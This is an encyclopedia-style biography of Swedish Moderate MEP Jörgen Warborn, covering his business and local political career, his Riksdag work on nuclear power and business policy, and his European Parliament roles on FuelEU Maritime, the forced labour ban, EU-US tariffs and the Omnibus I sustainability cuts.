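# Jörgen Warborn: Swedish Moderate politician and Member of the European Parliament

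## Who is Jörgen Warborn, and how did he reach the European Parliament?

Jörgen Warborn (born 23 January 1969) is a Swedish businessman and Moderate Party politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. He speaks for the European People's Party (EPP) group on international trade, and he led the Parliament's work on Omnibus I, the 2025 proposal to cut back EU rules on corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence. He is also president of SME Global, a centre-right network for small and medium-sized companies (International Democracy Union, *SME Global of the IDU welcomes Jörgen Warborn as new President*). Before joining the European Parliament, he worked in IT and communications, ran his home municipality of Varberg on the Swedish west coast, and spent almost five years in Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag.

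### The party, the group and the jobs an MEP can hold

The Moderate Party (Moderaterna) is Sweden's main centre-right party. Its leader, Ulf Kristersson, lost his majority in the September 2026 election but remained prime minister because the parties to his left could not agree on a government. The Riksdag confirmed him for a second term on 30 November (Cole, *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*, 2026). His new cabinet includes the Moderates, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals, who together hold 136 of the 349 seats (Xinhua, *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda*, 2026). Warborn is not on the full list of ministers in Land's *Här är alla ministrar i nya regeringen 2026* (2026).

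Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups, not by country. The Moderates belong to the EPP Group, which describes itself as centre-right and as the Parliament's largest and oldest group. Sweden's Christian Democrats also belong to it.

Most of the detailed work on EU laws happens in committees. Full members of a committee can always vote. Substitutes may speak, propose amendments and even take charge of a law, but they vote only when a full member from their political group is away. According to the European Parliament's Stockholm office, Warborn is a full member of the trade committee, INTA, and a substitute on the committees for employment, industry and legal affairs. He led the legal affairs committee's work on Omnibus I as a substitute.

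When the European Commission proposes a law, the Parliament sends it to a committee, and the political groups compete to lead on it. The winning group names a rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position, seeks a majority for it, and then negotiates the final text with the Council, which represents the national governments. Each of the other groups can name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal, puts forward that group's amendments and takes part in the negotiations.

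Warborn is the EPP Group's trade coordinator. A coordinator leads a group's members on one committee, divides the reports among them and speaks for the group there. According to the EPP Group's *Vademecum of the Members*, its coordinators also sit on the group's Bureau with the presidency and the heads of the national delegations. The Bureau is responsible for strategic and political decisions.

### Business before politics

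Warborn started his first company at 17, according to his profile on the EPP Group's website, *Jörgen Warborn*. He studied in three countries: economics and leadership in Monaco, at its International University, then international relations at the London School of Economics. He also took entrepreneurship at Babson College, a business school outside Boston.

According to the CV he filed with the Parliament, Warborn worked in business from 1996 to 2010, in a series of IT, telecoms and communications posts. He also sat on the board of Företagarna, a Swedish association that represents owners of small and medium-sized companies. His group's profile describes the same years more loosely, saying he started and managed "several small businesses", mainly in IT and marketing, without naming them or indicating their size. Both accounts come from Warborn or his group, and they are better evidence of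 the kind of business he was in than of how well he did at it.

### The 1994 referendum and Varberg

Warborn entered politics through the campaign for EU membership, about ten years before he became active in the Moderate Party. Sweden voted on membership on 13 November 1994, and the Yes side won with just over 52 per cent. Warborn, then 25, led the Yes campaign in Halland, the county south of Gothenburg where Varberg lies. The campaign included 14 parties and organisations, so part of his job was holding the coalition together.

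After his years abroad he moved back to Varberg in 2005 and became active in the Moderates. He joined the municipal council in 2006.

Warborn became mayor on 1 January 2011, when he took over from Gösta Bergenheim, although several biographies, including the EPP Group's, date his term from the 2010 election. In Sweden, a mayor is the leading politician on the municipality's executive board, appointed by the council after each local election rather than elected directly. Warborn stayed until the end of 2014, when Ann-Charlotte Stenkil succeeded him. For his last three months as mayor, he was also a member of the Riksdag.

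Varberg also has one of Sweden's nuclear power stations, Ringhals, and nuclear power was among the first issues he took up in Stockholm.

### The Riksdag, 2014–2019

Warborn represented Halland in the Riksdag from 29 September 2014 to 1 July 2019, according to the parliament's page on him, *Jörgen Warborn (Mod)*. Voters re-elected him in 2018. The Moderates were in opposition to a government led by the Social Democrats throughout his time there.

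In the Riksdag, he was mostly a deputy member of committees. He was a deputy on social insurance for the whole 2014–2018 term, and also served as a deputy on industry and trade until September 2016 and on taxation after that. In February 2018 he added finance. His only full committee seat was on civil affairs, from October 2018 to February 2019. When he left the Riksdag, he was a deputy on finance, industry and trade, and EU affairs. He also belonged to the Swedish delegation to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. The Riksdag lists him in the delegation from November 2018 to June 2019, while his EPP profile gives the year as 2019.

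Less than three weeks after taking his seat, Warborn submitted an interpellation, a formal question that a minister answers in the chamber, about safety requirements for nuclear power. The new government wanted the industry to pay more of the costs it imposed on society, and had mentioned a higher fee for nuclear waste and stricter safety rules. Warborn addressed the question to Ibrahim Baylan, a Social Democrat, but the climate and environment minister, Åsa Romson of the Green Party, answered it.

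In November 2014 he followed this with a motion, a member's proposal for the Riksdag to vote on, calling for continued analysis of replacement reactors. He cited secure energy supply and the competitiveness of Swedish companies. The Riksdag rejected the motion. He and party colleagues later wrote another, *Kärnkraft för klimatet, jobben och trygg elförsörjning* ("Nuclear power for the climate, jobs and a secure electricity supply"), which Sveriges riksdag dates to 29 November 2018. It asked members to endorse the importance of nuclear power for Swedish energy production. By then his case for nuclear power also included the climate, at least in the title.

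On business policy, Warborn tended to question the details of measures. The government's 2017 budget proposed lowering the employer's contribution, a payroll charge, for businesses hiring their first employee. In a written question of October 2016, listed by Sveriges riksdag, he objected that the relief would go only to sole traders, leaving out founders who had set up limited companies. He pointed out that running a business as a sole trader carries a greater risk.

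Two months later he questioned the government about impact assessments, the studies of what a proposed rule will cost and whom it will affect. In the interpellation, listed by Sveriges riksdag, he argued that simpler rules were urgent if Swedish business was to become more innovative, and that jobs come from companies that grow and hire. He addressed it to the finance minister, Magdalena Andersson, but the minister for enterprise, Mikael Damberg, answered. Warborn later made a similar argument about EU law.

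Other papers from his first year concern young entrepreneurs, copyright, the creative industries and private companies in publicly funded welfare. He also asked for more support for Drivhuset, an organisation that helps students start companies, and the Riksdag turned that down as well. The papers are good evidence of his interests but not of his effectiveness, because motions from opposition members seldom pass. The Riksdag approved four of the 29 points in a broader Moderate motion on jobs and enterprise, which it also lists on his page.

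### The Moderates' business council

In 2016, while still in the Riksdag, Warborn became national chairman of Moderata företagarrådet, the Moderates' business council. The council develops enterprise policy from the point of view of people who run companies and advises the party, which makes the decisions. It also has local councils below the national one.

At the party board's request, the council drew up proposals for developing Moderate business policy in municipalities and regions. It collected ideas from its local branches, companies, business organisations and elected politicians, and the result was Moderaterna's *Företagspolitik på kommunal och regional nivå* (2022). Much of the report is practical. It proposes that municipalities charge for inspections after carrying them out, not in advance, and that a business be compensated when the municipality misses its own deadline for a decision.

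The council's longer complaint was about the number of rules. It counted 1,200 laws, 2,200 ordinances and 8,100 further regulations and pieces of official guidance that a Swedish business owner has to deal with. It estimated that about half of the burden on companies comes from EU legislation, and wanted Sweden to write EU directives into national law at the minimum level they allow. It said the Moderates had pushed through an EU target of cutting the administrative burden on small companies by up to 30 per cent, and wanted Sweden to adopt the same target.

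Warborn was no longer chairman of the council by February 2021, though he was still a member. The signature page of the council's report from that month shows Anna af Sillén as chair and Warborn among the other members. Some accounts say his chairmanship ended in 2019, when he left for Brussels, which is consistent with the report but not confirmed by it. His EPP profile lists him as chairman "since 2016" with no end date, but the profile is out of date, as it still describes the 2019–2024 term as the current one. The parliament's page, which uses biographies supplied by members, lists the chairmanship without dates.

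### Two European elections

Sweden elects its MEPs from a single nationwide constituency. Parties that win at least 4 per cent of the vote receive seats in proportion to their votes. Voters choose a party's ballot paper and may also cast a personal vote by marking one candidate on it.

A candidate moves ahead of the party's list order only with personal votes from at least 5 per cent of the party's voters. If several candidates reach that threshold, the one with the most personal votes goes first. The party's remaining seats go to its other candidates in list order.

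Warborn was third on the Moderate list in both 2019 and 2024. The party won four seats each time, and the same four people took them.

| Moderate MEP | Personal votes, 2019 | Personal votes, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas Tobé | 150,726 | 173,223 |
| Jessica Polfjärd | 17,945 | 16,160 |
| Jörgen Warborn | 13,503 | 12,072 |
| Arba Kokalari | 10,284 | 6,750 |

The Moderates received roughly 700,000 votes in 2019 and somewhat more in 2024, so the 5 per cent threshold was about 35,000 personal votes or slightly more. Only Tobé, who already headed the list, cleared it. Fewer than 2 per cent of the party's voters gave Warborn a personal vote in each election, and his total fell by about a tenth between the two. He was third on a list that won four seats, so he would have been elected without any personal votes.

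The party therefore made the decisive choice when it drew up its list. It chose its leading candidates for the 2024 election in October 2023, when Warborn had been an MEP for four years. Swedish politicians who are not nationally known usually reach the Parliament this way, which gives them good reason to stay on friendly terms with the party at home.

He took his seat on 2 July 2019, the day after he left the Riksdag, and his current term runs until July 2029. The most recent speeches on the European Parliament's *Jörgen Warborn* page are from 9 March 2026, when he spoke in Swedish in a debate on the quality of EU law-making.

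## What has he done on trade and in the Parliament's committees?

Trade has been Warborn's main subject since he became an MEP, and the international trade committee (INTA) is the only standing committee where he has been a full member. But he has led work on his biggest laws as a substitute on other committees, steering FuelEU Maritime, a law on cleaner ship fuels, through the transport committee and later Omnibus I through the legal affairs committee.

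### Committee seats

| | 2019–2024 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full member | International trade (INTA) | International trade (INTA) |
| Substitute | Transport and tourism; budgets | Industry, research and energy; legal affairs; employment and social affairs |
| Temporary committees | Inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware; special committee on artificial intelligence | |

The Pegasus inquiry examined how governments had used commercial spyware that can take over a person's phone.

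These records show no seat for Warborn on IMCO, the committee for the internal market and consumer protection, in either term. The European Parliament's Stockholm office lists his party colleague Arba Kokalari as the Moderate member of that committee. Warborn's documented link to IMCO is the ban on products made with forced labour, which IMCO and INTA handled together.

He has also sat on delegations, which maintain contact with parliaments outside the EU. In his first term he was a member of the delegation for Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and a substitute on the one for China. The EPP Group now lists him on the delegations for the United Kingdom and Southeast Asia, and on two that deal with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries.

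### FuelEU Maritime

The Commission proposed FuelEU Maritime on 14 July 2021 as part of "Fit for 55", a package of laws meant to cut the EU's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55 per cent below 1990 levels by 2030. Warborn was rapporteur for the transport committee, which led the Parliament's work on the proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022).

The law limits greenhouse gas intensity, meaning the emissions for each unit of energy a ship uses on board. It does not cap total emissions, so a shipping company can run more voyages and still comply if its fuel is clean enough. The limit is 2 per cent below the 2020 level of 91.16 grams of CO2 per megajoule from 2025 and 6 per cent below it from 2030, and then falls much faster.

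The rules apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce about 90 per cent of shipping's CO2. They cover all the energy a ship uses between EU ports, but only half of what it uses on voyages into or out of the EU.

The Parliament and the Commission disagreed about the steps from 2035 onwards. The table shows the cuts each proposed and those in the final law, as the Parliament published them in *Sustainable maritime fuels (FuelEU Maritime Initiative)* and *Fit for 55*. The last column converts the final cuts into grams.

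| From | Commission's proposal | Parliament, October 2022 | Final law | Final limit (g CO2 per MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 13% | 20% | 14.5% | 77.9 |
| 2040 | 26% | 38% | 31% | 62.9 |
| 2045 | 59% | 64% | 62% | 34.6 |
| 2050 | 75% | 80% | 80% | 18.2 |

The tougher figures in the Parliament's column did not come from Warborn. In February 2022 he told the committee that alternative fuels were still expensive and that consumers, households and small industries would bear the cost. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe headlined its report *'FuelEU Maritime', Jörgen Warborn warns not to be too ambitious with targets*.

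His draft that spring kept the Commission's level of ambition, ship types and geographical scope. He changed the provisions on compliance costs, the calculation of emission factors (how much each fuel is counted as emitting) and how the law should develop over time. He also wanted the Commission to propose compensation for compliance costs, as Agence Europe reported in *'FuelEU Maritime', European Parliament rapporteur wants Commission to present compensation measures*.

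The political groups tabled almost 690 amendments, and some MEPs wanted to double the thresholds for renewable fuels. Warborn answered in May that the existing levels would already be difficult to reach and that producing the fuels takes time, according to Agence Europe's *'FuelEU Maritime', Jörgen Warborn plays it safe*.

The committee adopted the report, including the higher cuts, on 3 October 2022. Agence Europe's *'FuelEU Maritime', report by Jörgen Warborn adopted by European Parliament* records that the full Parliament approved it on 19 October by 451 votes to 137, with 54 abstentions, and rejected every amendment from the floor. To win his majority, Warborn had accepted a stricter text than he had started with, but he still defended it. In the EPP Group's *Decarbonise maritime transport while remaining competitive* (2022), he said the Parliament was speeding up the green transition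 "in a responsible way" that would protect industry, families and jobs.

The report also called for ships to get at least 2 per cent of their energy from renewable fuels of non-biological origin from 2030. These fuels are made with renewable electricity, and the industry calls them e-fuels. Members also asked for an Ocean Fund to return revenue from emissions allowances to the maritime sector, and for exemptions on some passenger routes to small islands. They wanted the Commission to watch for cargo moving to ports just outside the EU, which is a risk when a rule depends on where a ship docks.

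Warborn then negotiated with the Council, and the two sides reached a deal on 23 March 2023. The Parliament got all of the extra cut it wanted for 2050 but only 1.5 of the 7 extra percentage points it wanted for 2035. It also agreed to delay the 2 per cent e-fuel requirement to 2034 and to apply it only if e-fuels make up less than 1 per cent of the fuel mix in 2031. Until then, owners who use e-fuels earn extra credit towards their targets.

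Container and passenger ships will also have to plug into shore power in major EU ports from 2030, with exceptions such as stays under two hours. The Commission must review the law by 2028 and consider extending it to smaller ships.

The Parliament passed the final text of FuelEU Maritime on 11 July 2023 by 555 votes to 48, with 25 abstentions (European Parliament, *Sustainable maritime fuels (FuelEU Maritime Initiative)*, 2023). It entered into force that October. Warborn called it "by far the world's most ambitious path to maritime decarbonisation". He said that Europeans should not pay for the whole world's climate efforts and that the law would force other countries to act too.

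Industry was fairly positive. In *Europe's ports see Fit for 55 vote on AFIR and FuelEU Maritime* (2022), the European Sea Ports Organisation welcomed the Parliament's position but called the framework "extremely challenging for ports". Shipowners worried about fuel supply because the law puts the duty on shipping companies, not fuel producers. In *FuelEU vote*, the European shipowners' association, ECSA, asked the Commission to act on fuel suppliers if they could not meet demand.

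Environmentalists were divided over the deal, sometimes within the same organisation. In *The beginning of the end for dirty shipping fuels*, the campaign group Transport & Environment welcomed it as the world's first green shipping fuels law. But the group's later modelling, in *The impact of FuelEU Maritime on European shipping*, found that oil-based fuels and fossil gas would probably still meet most of the demand until 2045, and that ships could keep using liquefied natural gas into the 2050s.

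Jutta Paulus, a German Green MEP, called FuelEU Maritime a "Swiss cheese" law with many exceptions and "microscopic quotas" for the 2020s, according to Argus Media. Karima Delli, the French Green who chaired the transport committee, regretted that the Parliament had not secured carbon neutrality by 2050, Mangin reported in *'FuelEU Maritime', European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional political agreement*.

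The critics have a good case on the early years, because the limits up to 2035 ended up close to the Commission's proposal and therefore to what Warborn had originally supported. The steep cuts come in the 2040s, when later politicians will have to hold to them. But ships last for decades, so an owner ordering one now has to plan for the 2040s limits.

The law also brought him some attention outside the committee. On 31 October 2022, The Parliament Magazine profiled him in *Jörgen Warborn on his journey from EU campaigner to EU shipping legislator*. In the introduction, the magazine said the law had been "hailed as a breakthrough for both climate and trade" and asked whether it went far enough for the EU's 2050 goals.

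### The ban on products made with forced labour

In September 2022 the Commission proposed to ban products made with forced labour from the EU market. The ban covers imports, exports and goods made in the EU, in every sector, including their components. IMCO and INTA shared the work, with Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Socialist, as rapporteur for IMCO and Samira Rafaela, a Dutch liberal, for INTA. A European Parliament briefing (2023) lists Warborn and Krzysztof Hetman of Poland as the EPP's shadow rapporteurs.

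The main dispute was over the burden of proof. Under the Commission's proposal, the authorities would investigate and ban a product once they had evidence of forced labour. The Socialist and Green groups wanted companies to have to prove that their products were made without forced labour. So did Anti-Slavery International and the European Trade Union Confederation, according to Agence Europe's *Future instrument banning forced labour products subject to many grievances*. Their argument is strongest where a state organises the forced labour, because outside inspectors are unlikely to be able to collect evidence there.

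The two committees partly agreed. In October 2023 they voted by 66 to none, with 10 abstentions, to reverse the burden of proof for goods from high-risk areas. This became the Parliament's negotiating position, as set out in its *Regulation on prohibiting products made with forced labour on the Union market*.

The clause was removed in negotiations with the Council. When the two sides reached a deal on 5 March 2024, Warborn listed the removal among the EPP's main achievements, saying in the EPP Group's *Abolish forced labour, not our SMEs* (2024) that the clause would have created "more uncertainty and burden" for companies. He also wanted help for small businesses. The law has an article on supporting them, and he pointed to a hotline in each company's own country that would give live advice on complying.

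The EPP can take only part of the credit for the first point. The Commission had never proposed reversing the burden of proof, and the national governments' position gave the Commission a larger role in proving forced labour. Warborn therefore had both the Commission and the governments on his side against Parliament's formal position. His opponents kept the requirement that the Commission list the sectors and regions where states impose forced labour, and the authorities will use that list when deciding what to investigate.

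If investigators find forced labour, the company must withdraw the goods and donate, recycle or destroy them. It may sell the product in the EU again once it has removed forced labour from its supply chain. MEPs approved the law by 555 votes to 6, with 45 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Products made with forced labour to be banned from EU single market*. The law entered into force in December 2024, and EU countries have three years from then to start applying it.

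### Speaking for the EPP on trade

Warborn began as the EPP's vice-coordinator on INTA and later became coordinator. The group was already calling him its trade spokesman in March 2024. The job matters because EU countries have handed trade policy to the Union, so Sweden cannot set its own tariffs or sign its own trade deals. The Commission negotiates with other countries, but the Parliament must approve trade agreements and decides with the Council on laws that change EU tariffs.

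Željana Zovko, a Croatian MEP, handled the 2025 tariff deal with the United States for the EPP. Warborn stood in for her in at least one negotiating meeting and argued the group's case to journalists.

### The United States

Warborn at first took a hard line in public on President Donald Trump's tariffs. On 12 July 2025, the EPP Group answered Trump's latest threats with the slogan "Negotiate if possible, retaliate if necessary", in a statement that quoted Warborn (EPP Group, *US Tariffs*, 2025). Two weeks later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen met Trump, and the same day Warborn called the resulting 15 per cent tariff "a blatant breach of WTO [World Trade Organization] principles" and a serious blow to European industry (EPP Group, *US tariffs*, 2025).

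He nevertheless supported accepting the deal, telling the Parliament that it "is not perfect" but that the EU had security reasons to agree to it, according to CE Report's *EU secures lower tariffs, gains advantage for European businesses*. In the same debate, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, rejected the charge that the EU had sold out and said the agreement had prevented tariffs of 30 to 50 per cent. Warborn's support for the deal was compatible with his earlier statement, since he blamed Washington for the tariff but thought a trade war would be worse, though his support did make retaliation a good deal less likely.

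In January 2026, Trump threatened an extra 10 per cent tariff on eight European countries that had joined a military exercise to protect Greenland. Most of the mainstream groups quickly favoured suspending the Parliament's work on the deal. The EU also has an anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate when another country uses trade to force a political decision. The title of Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, EPP shows little inclination to mobilise anti-coercion tool* indicates that the EPP was much less keen on using it.

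When the talks on the tariff laws stalled, the EPP proposed a new clause to break the deadlock. Valérie Hayer, leader of the liberal Renew Europe group, called the agreement "unbalanced" and said it had brought neither stability nor predictability. Warborn replied that he had heard no other ideas, and that some people seemed "more anti-Trump than pro-European", according to Agence Europe's *EPP group proposes new clause to break deadlock in negotiations*. That was unfair to Hayer, who had objected to the terms of the deal. Trump's threats over Greenland had also given members reason to doubt the deal would hold.

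Warborn answered such doubts with a "sunrise clause", under which the agreement would start only once the United States had fully met its commitments. In the EPP Group's *Make trade with the US predictable*, he said his group had pushed for the clause. The group also stressed that US tariffs on steel and aluminium had to fall to 15 per cent at most, with EU measures ready to apply automatically if needed.

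The Parliament and the Council settled the terms in May 2026. The main regulation removes EU duties on American industrial goods and expires at the end of 2029 unless the EU renews it. It sets conditions on steel and aluminium products and includes a safeguard mechanism for European industry and farming, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*. Eunews (2026) reported that the EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the European Conservatives and Reformists approved of it, while the Left was unhappy.

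The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, less than three weeks before Trump's deadline of 4 July. He had threatened "much higher" tariffs if the EU kept its duties on American industrial goods beyond that date. In the headline of *US tariffs*, the EPP Group said it had delivered certainty while "others risked renewed trade war". The South China Morning Post ran a Reuters report under a blunter headline, *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026). Both descriptions are reasonable, since European exporters got a known tariff rate on a timetable set in Washington.

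### Mercosur and China

The EPP also responded to American tariffs by calling for more trade with other countries. The EPP Group's *Tariffs undermine trust* urged the EU to finalise its agreements with Mercosur and Mexico and to speed up talks with India and Indonesia. It also called for fewer trade barriers within the EU, citing an International Monetary Fund estimate that these are equivalent to a tariff of 45 per cent on manufactured goods and 110 per cent on services. Many European farmers, especially in France, oppose the Mercosur agreement because they expect cheaper South American beef and poultry to undercut them.

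The EPP Group has tried to be firm with China while avoiding confrontation. It has warned about the trade deficit in *Europe must wake up to the China trade gap*, but a September 2026 Euronews report was headlined *EU's largest political group doesn't want confrontation with China*. These positions are better evidence of the line Warborn has to represent as coordinator than of his personal views.

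In November, MEPs urged the Commission to use "horizontal" trade defences, which cover many sectors at once instead of one product at a time. They also asked it to ease the regulatory burden on European companies, according to Euronews' *EU must move beyond piecemeal trade deals with China, MEPs warn* (2026).

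## What part has he played in the EPP's drive to cut rules for business?

From March 2025 until the final vote that December, Warborn led the Parliament's work on Omnibus I, the first major package in the EU's effort to simplify its rules. The law exempts most of the companies covered by two recent sustainability laws from their duties under those laws. He relied on votes from parties to the right of the EPP to get his version through the Parliament.

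### What the two laws required

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to publish reports on how social and environmental matters affect their business, and how their business affects people and the environment. It covered about 50,000 companies, including small and medium-sized ones listed on a stock exchange.

EU governments approved the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) in May 2024. Beyond disclosure, it requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and supply chains, and to deal with what they find. The original version also allowed victims to hold companies liable under EU-wide conditions, and required companies to have a "transition plan" for bringing their business into line with the Paris climate agreement. The Commission estimated that it covered about 6,000 EU companies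 and 900 from outside the EU.

Both laws exempted most small companies but affected them anyway, because large customers asked them for information. Officials call this the "trickle-down effect", and it is central to the case for the cuts.

### The Commission's proposal and Warborn's draft

On 26 February 2025, the Commission presented Omnibus I, which proposed limiting the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees. This would remove about 80 per cent of the companies covered, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on simplification omnibus I and II* (2025). The proposal kept the size threshold for due diligence but reduced the duties. Companies would normally check only their direct suppliers in depth, and would review their checks every five years instead of every year. National law would determine when victims could claim damages.

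A separate proposal delayed both laws while politicians argued over the content. The European Parliament approved the delay in April by 531 votes to 69, with 17 abstentions, according to its *Sustainability and due diligence*.

Warborn took over the main proposal in March, according to Table.Media's *Omnibus sustainability* (2025). He published his draft on 12 June, which set a single threshold of 3,000 employees and €450 million in turnover for both laws. "I'm entering this process with a clear ambition: to cut costs for businesses", he said in Reuters' *Lead EU lawmaker on sustainability laws proposes more cuts*, adding that he would go further than the Commission.

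The draft also removed the duty to adopt a transition plan. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could keep a supplier linked to abuses only if dropping it would do more harm than the abuses. Warborn would have let the company weigh its own losses too, provided it justified the decision to the authorities. He also wanted to stop EU countries from adding stricter national rules, a practice the Moderates' business council had complained about in Sweden.

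Warborn did not want to abolish the due diligence law, although German chancellor Friedrich Merz and French president Emmanuel Macron had called for that. The law firm Gibson Dunn suggested in its *EU Omnibus Simplification Package Update* (2025) that he might have asked for deep cuts to leave himself room to negotiate.

The table shows the size an EU company had to exceed at each stage. Where there are two figures, the company had to exceed both unless otherwise noted.

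| Stage | Reporting (CSRD) | Due diligence (CSDDD) |
|---|---|---|
| Original laws | Any two of: 250 employees, €50m turnover, €25m balance sheet | 1,000 employees, €450m turnover |
| Commission, February 2025 | 1,000 employees, and either €50m turnover or €25m balance sheet | Unchanged |
| Warborn's draft, June 2025 | 3,000 employees, €450m turnover | 3,000 employees, €450m turnover |
| Committee, October 2025 | 1,000 employees, €450m turnover | 5,000 employees, €1.5bn turnover |
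| Parliament, November 2025 | 1,750 employees, €450m turnover | 5,000 employees, €1.5bn turnover |
| Final law | 1,000 employees, €450m turnover | 5,000 employees, €1.5bn turnover |

Both original laws covered, for example, a manufacturer with 1,500 employees and a turnover of €600 million. Warborn's draft would have exempted it from both. Under the final law it must still publish a sustainability report, but it has no due diligence duties under the CSDDD. A larger customer may still ask it about conditions in its factories, but only if the customer cannot reasonably get the information another way.

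The final law exempts more companies from due diligence than Warborn first proposed. The higher threshold matched the position national governments adopted on 23 June, so he is not solely responsible for how few companies remain covered.

### From the October deal to the final law

The EPP usually passes laws with the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and Renew Europe, and Warborn began by working with them. The three groups reached a last-minute deal on 8 October, based on amendments close to the governments' position, according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus MEPs opt in turn for a massive simplification of CSDDD*. The legal affairs committee approved it on 13 October by 17 votes to 6, with 2 abstentions.

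The deal kept compulsory transition plans and set the maximum fine at 5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Parliament's press release, reproduced in L24's *Sustainability reporting and due diligence simpler rules for fewer companies*. Companies would be liable under national law, but under a review clause the EU could later return to common rules.

Nine days later, the full Parliament rejected the committee's mandate by 318 votes to 309, with 34 abstentions. The European Parliament's *MEPs to vote on simplified sustainability and due diligence rules* (2025) announced that members would vote on amendments on 13 November instead.

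This time Warborn won with support from the EPP and three groups to its right: the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The Parliament adopted his text by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions. The adopted text dropped the transition plans, the review clause on liability and the percentage for fines. It also raised the reporting threshold to 1,750 employees, according to the press release reproduced in Sustainability Reports' *Sustainability reporting and due diligence* (2025). The Parliament's legislative summary of the same vote gives 1,000, which was the committee's figure.

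Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments announced a deal on 9 December. In the European Parliament's *Deal on updated sustainability reporting and due diligence rules* (2025), Warborn called it "a very good compromise". He had given up the higher reporting threshold and accepted a cap on fines of 3 per cent of turnover. His clearest gain from the November vote was getting rid of the transition plans, which the governments had wanted to keep in a weaker form.

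The Parliament approved the deal on 16 December by 428 votes to 218, with 17 abstentions. In the press release reproduced in BIA's *Simplified sustainability reporting and due diligence rules for businesses*, Warborn said "a broad majority" had backed him. Most Renew members and 14 Socialists voted for the deal, but 112 Socialists voted against it, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*. The EPP and the groups to its right supplied 348 votes, enough to pass the law without any other support. Sweden's members split ten to ten.

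EU governments gave the law final approval on 24 February 2026, and it entered into force on 18 March (Exten-Wright, 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). Companies still covered by the due diligence rules must comply from July 2029.

### The majority on the right

For years the mainstream groups had kept the far right out of negotiations, a practice called the *cordon sanitaire*. The EPP had already broken it on some resolutions and on a law against deforestation. Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’* explained that the November vote went further because it covered dozens of amendments and everyone could see it coming.

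The EPP can form a majority in the Parliament either with its usual partners, S&D and Renew, or with the three groups to its right. According to HowTheyVote.eu, the EPP had 188 of the 719 members in December 2025, S&D and Renew had 211 between them, and the three groups to the right had 191. S&D and Renew did not have the same choice, because even with the Greens and the Left they had only 310 members, too few to outvote the EPP and the right.

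Bas Eickhout, the Dutch co-president of the Greens, said the EPP was playing "a dangerous game". Sophie Wilmès, a Belgian member of Renew, objected that the Parliament would for the first time enter negotiations with a text produced by an open alliance with the far right. René Repasi, the German who negotiated for the Socialists, complained that the alliance had further diluted a "once-ambitious sustainability agenda". Tobiasz Bocheński, a Polish ECR member, welcomed "a new realism".

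Warborn told Agence Europe that he had tried to reach a deal with the centrist groups, but that "it didn't work out" and he then had to find a majority elsewhere. He said the centrist groups were still working together on other laws. Those groups said he had not taken up their efforts to compromise in the final days.

He had a reasonable point, since the Parliament had voted down the October compromise he had made with the centre. But the November text went beyond both that compromise and the governments' position, and on transition plans it returned to what he had wanted in June. The Swedish news agency TT, in an article carried by European Newsroom, said that he had sought far-right support to push through his proposals.

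### The case for the cuts and the objections

The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to reporting could save companies about €4.4 billion a year, and its changes to due diligence about €320 million. The final law differs from that proposal, so these figures are only a rough guide. Most of the estimated savings were in reporting, though much of the political fight was about due diligence.

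Supporters also say the cuts protect small suppliers. If a customer that reports under the CSRD asks for more information than a voluntary standard contains, companies with fewer than 1,000 employees can now refuse to provide the extra information. In the EPP Group's *Simplify Europe’s sustainability agenda without weakening it* (2025), Warborn said the aim was "to simplify, not weaken" the rules, and the group argued that companies could spend the savings on innovation and growth.

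Environmental groups thought even the October version of the cuts weakened the rules. ClientEarth's *Lawyers alarmed as European Parliament committee guts sustainable business rules* (2025) warned that the cuts would undermine years of work to prevent child labour and pollution in supply chains. WWF's *European Parliament Committee vote undermines corporate sustainability laws* (2025) objected most to the loss of EU-wide liability.

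Companies remain liable under national law, as the law's defenders can point out, but a victim's chances will now depend more on the country where the case is heard. This is also hard to reconcile with the EPP Group's stated aim, in *EPP drives simplification for EU businesses* (2025), of preventing "a patchwork of national rules".

Some investors warned that the cuts would weaken corporate accountability and make it harder to attract money for the EU's climate goals, Reuters reported. The Commission answers that exempt companies can still report voluntarily. That helps investors study companies with good results to report, but companies with damaging information have the least reason to disclose it.

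Business was not fully satisfied either. *Omnibus* (2025), by AmCham EU, a lobby group for American companies in Europe, welcomed the October committee vote but objected that the rules still reached too far outside the EU.

After civil society groups complained, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined how the Commission had prepared the proposal. In November 2025 she found maladministration in this case and two others. The Commission had not justified the urgency of the proposals or followed its own rules on transparent, evidence-based law-making, according to IENE's *EU Watchdog Accuses Commission of Lack of Transparency in 'Urgent' Proposals* (2025).

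The Commission has said those rules are not legally binding. The European Ombudsman thinks EU institutions should follow the rules they set for themselves. She closed the case on 23 June 2026 after concluding that it did not justify further inquiries.

She was criticising the Commission, which had published the proposal before Warborn took it over. Her criticism is still a little awkward for him, because he pressed the Swedish government about its impact assessments when he was in opposition.

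### Claims about lobbying

In late 2025, the Dutch research group SOMO published leaked documents from the "Competitiveness Roundtable", a group of eleven companies that included ExxonMobil, Chevron and TotalEnergies. According to SOMO's *The secretive cabal of US polluters*, the companies planned to "push" Warborn to side with right-wing parties as much as possible. SOMO said his draft and the Parliament's November position matched what the companies wanted on climate plans, liability and supply chains. It also said the companies' activities were not illegal.

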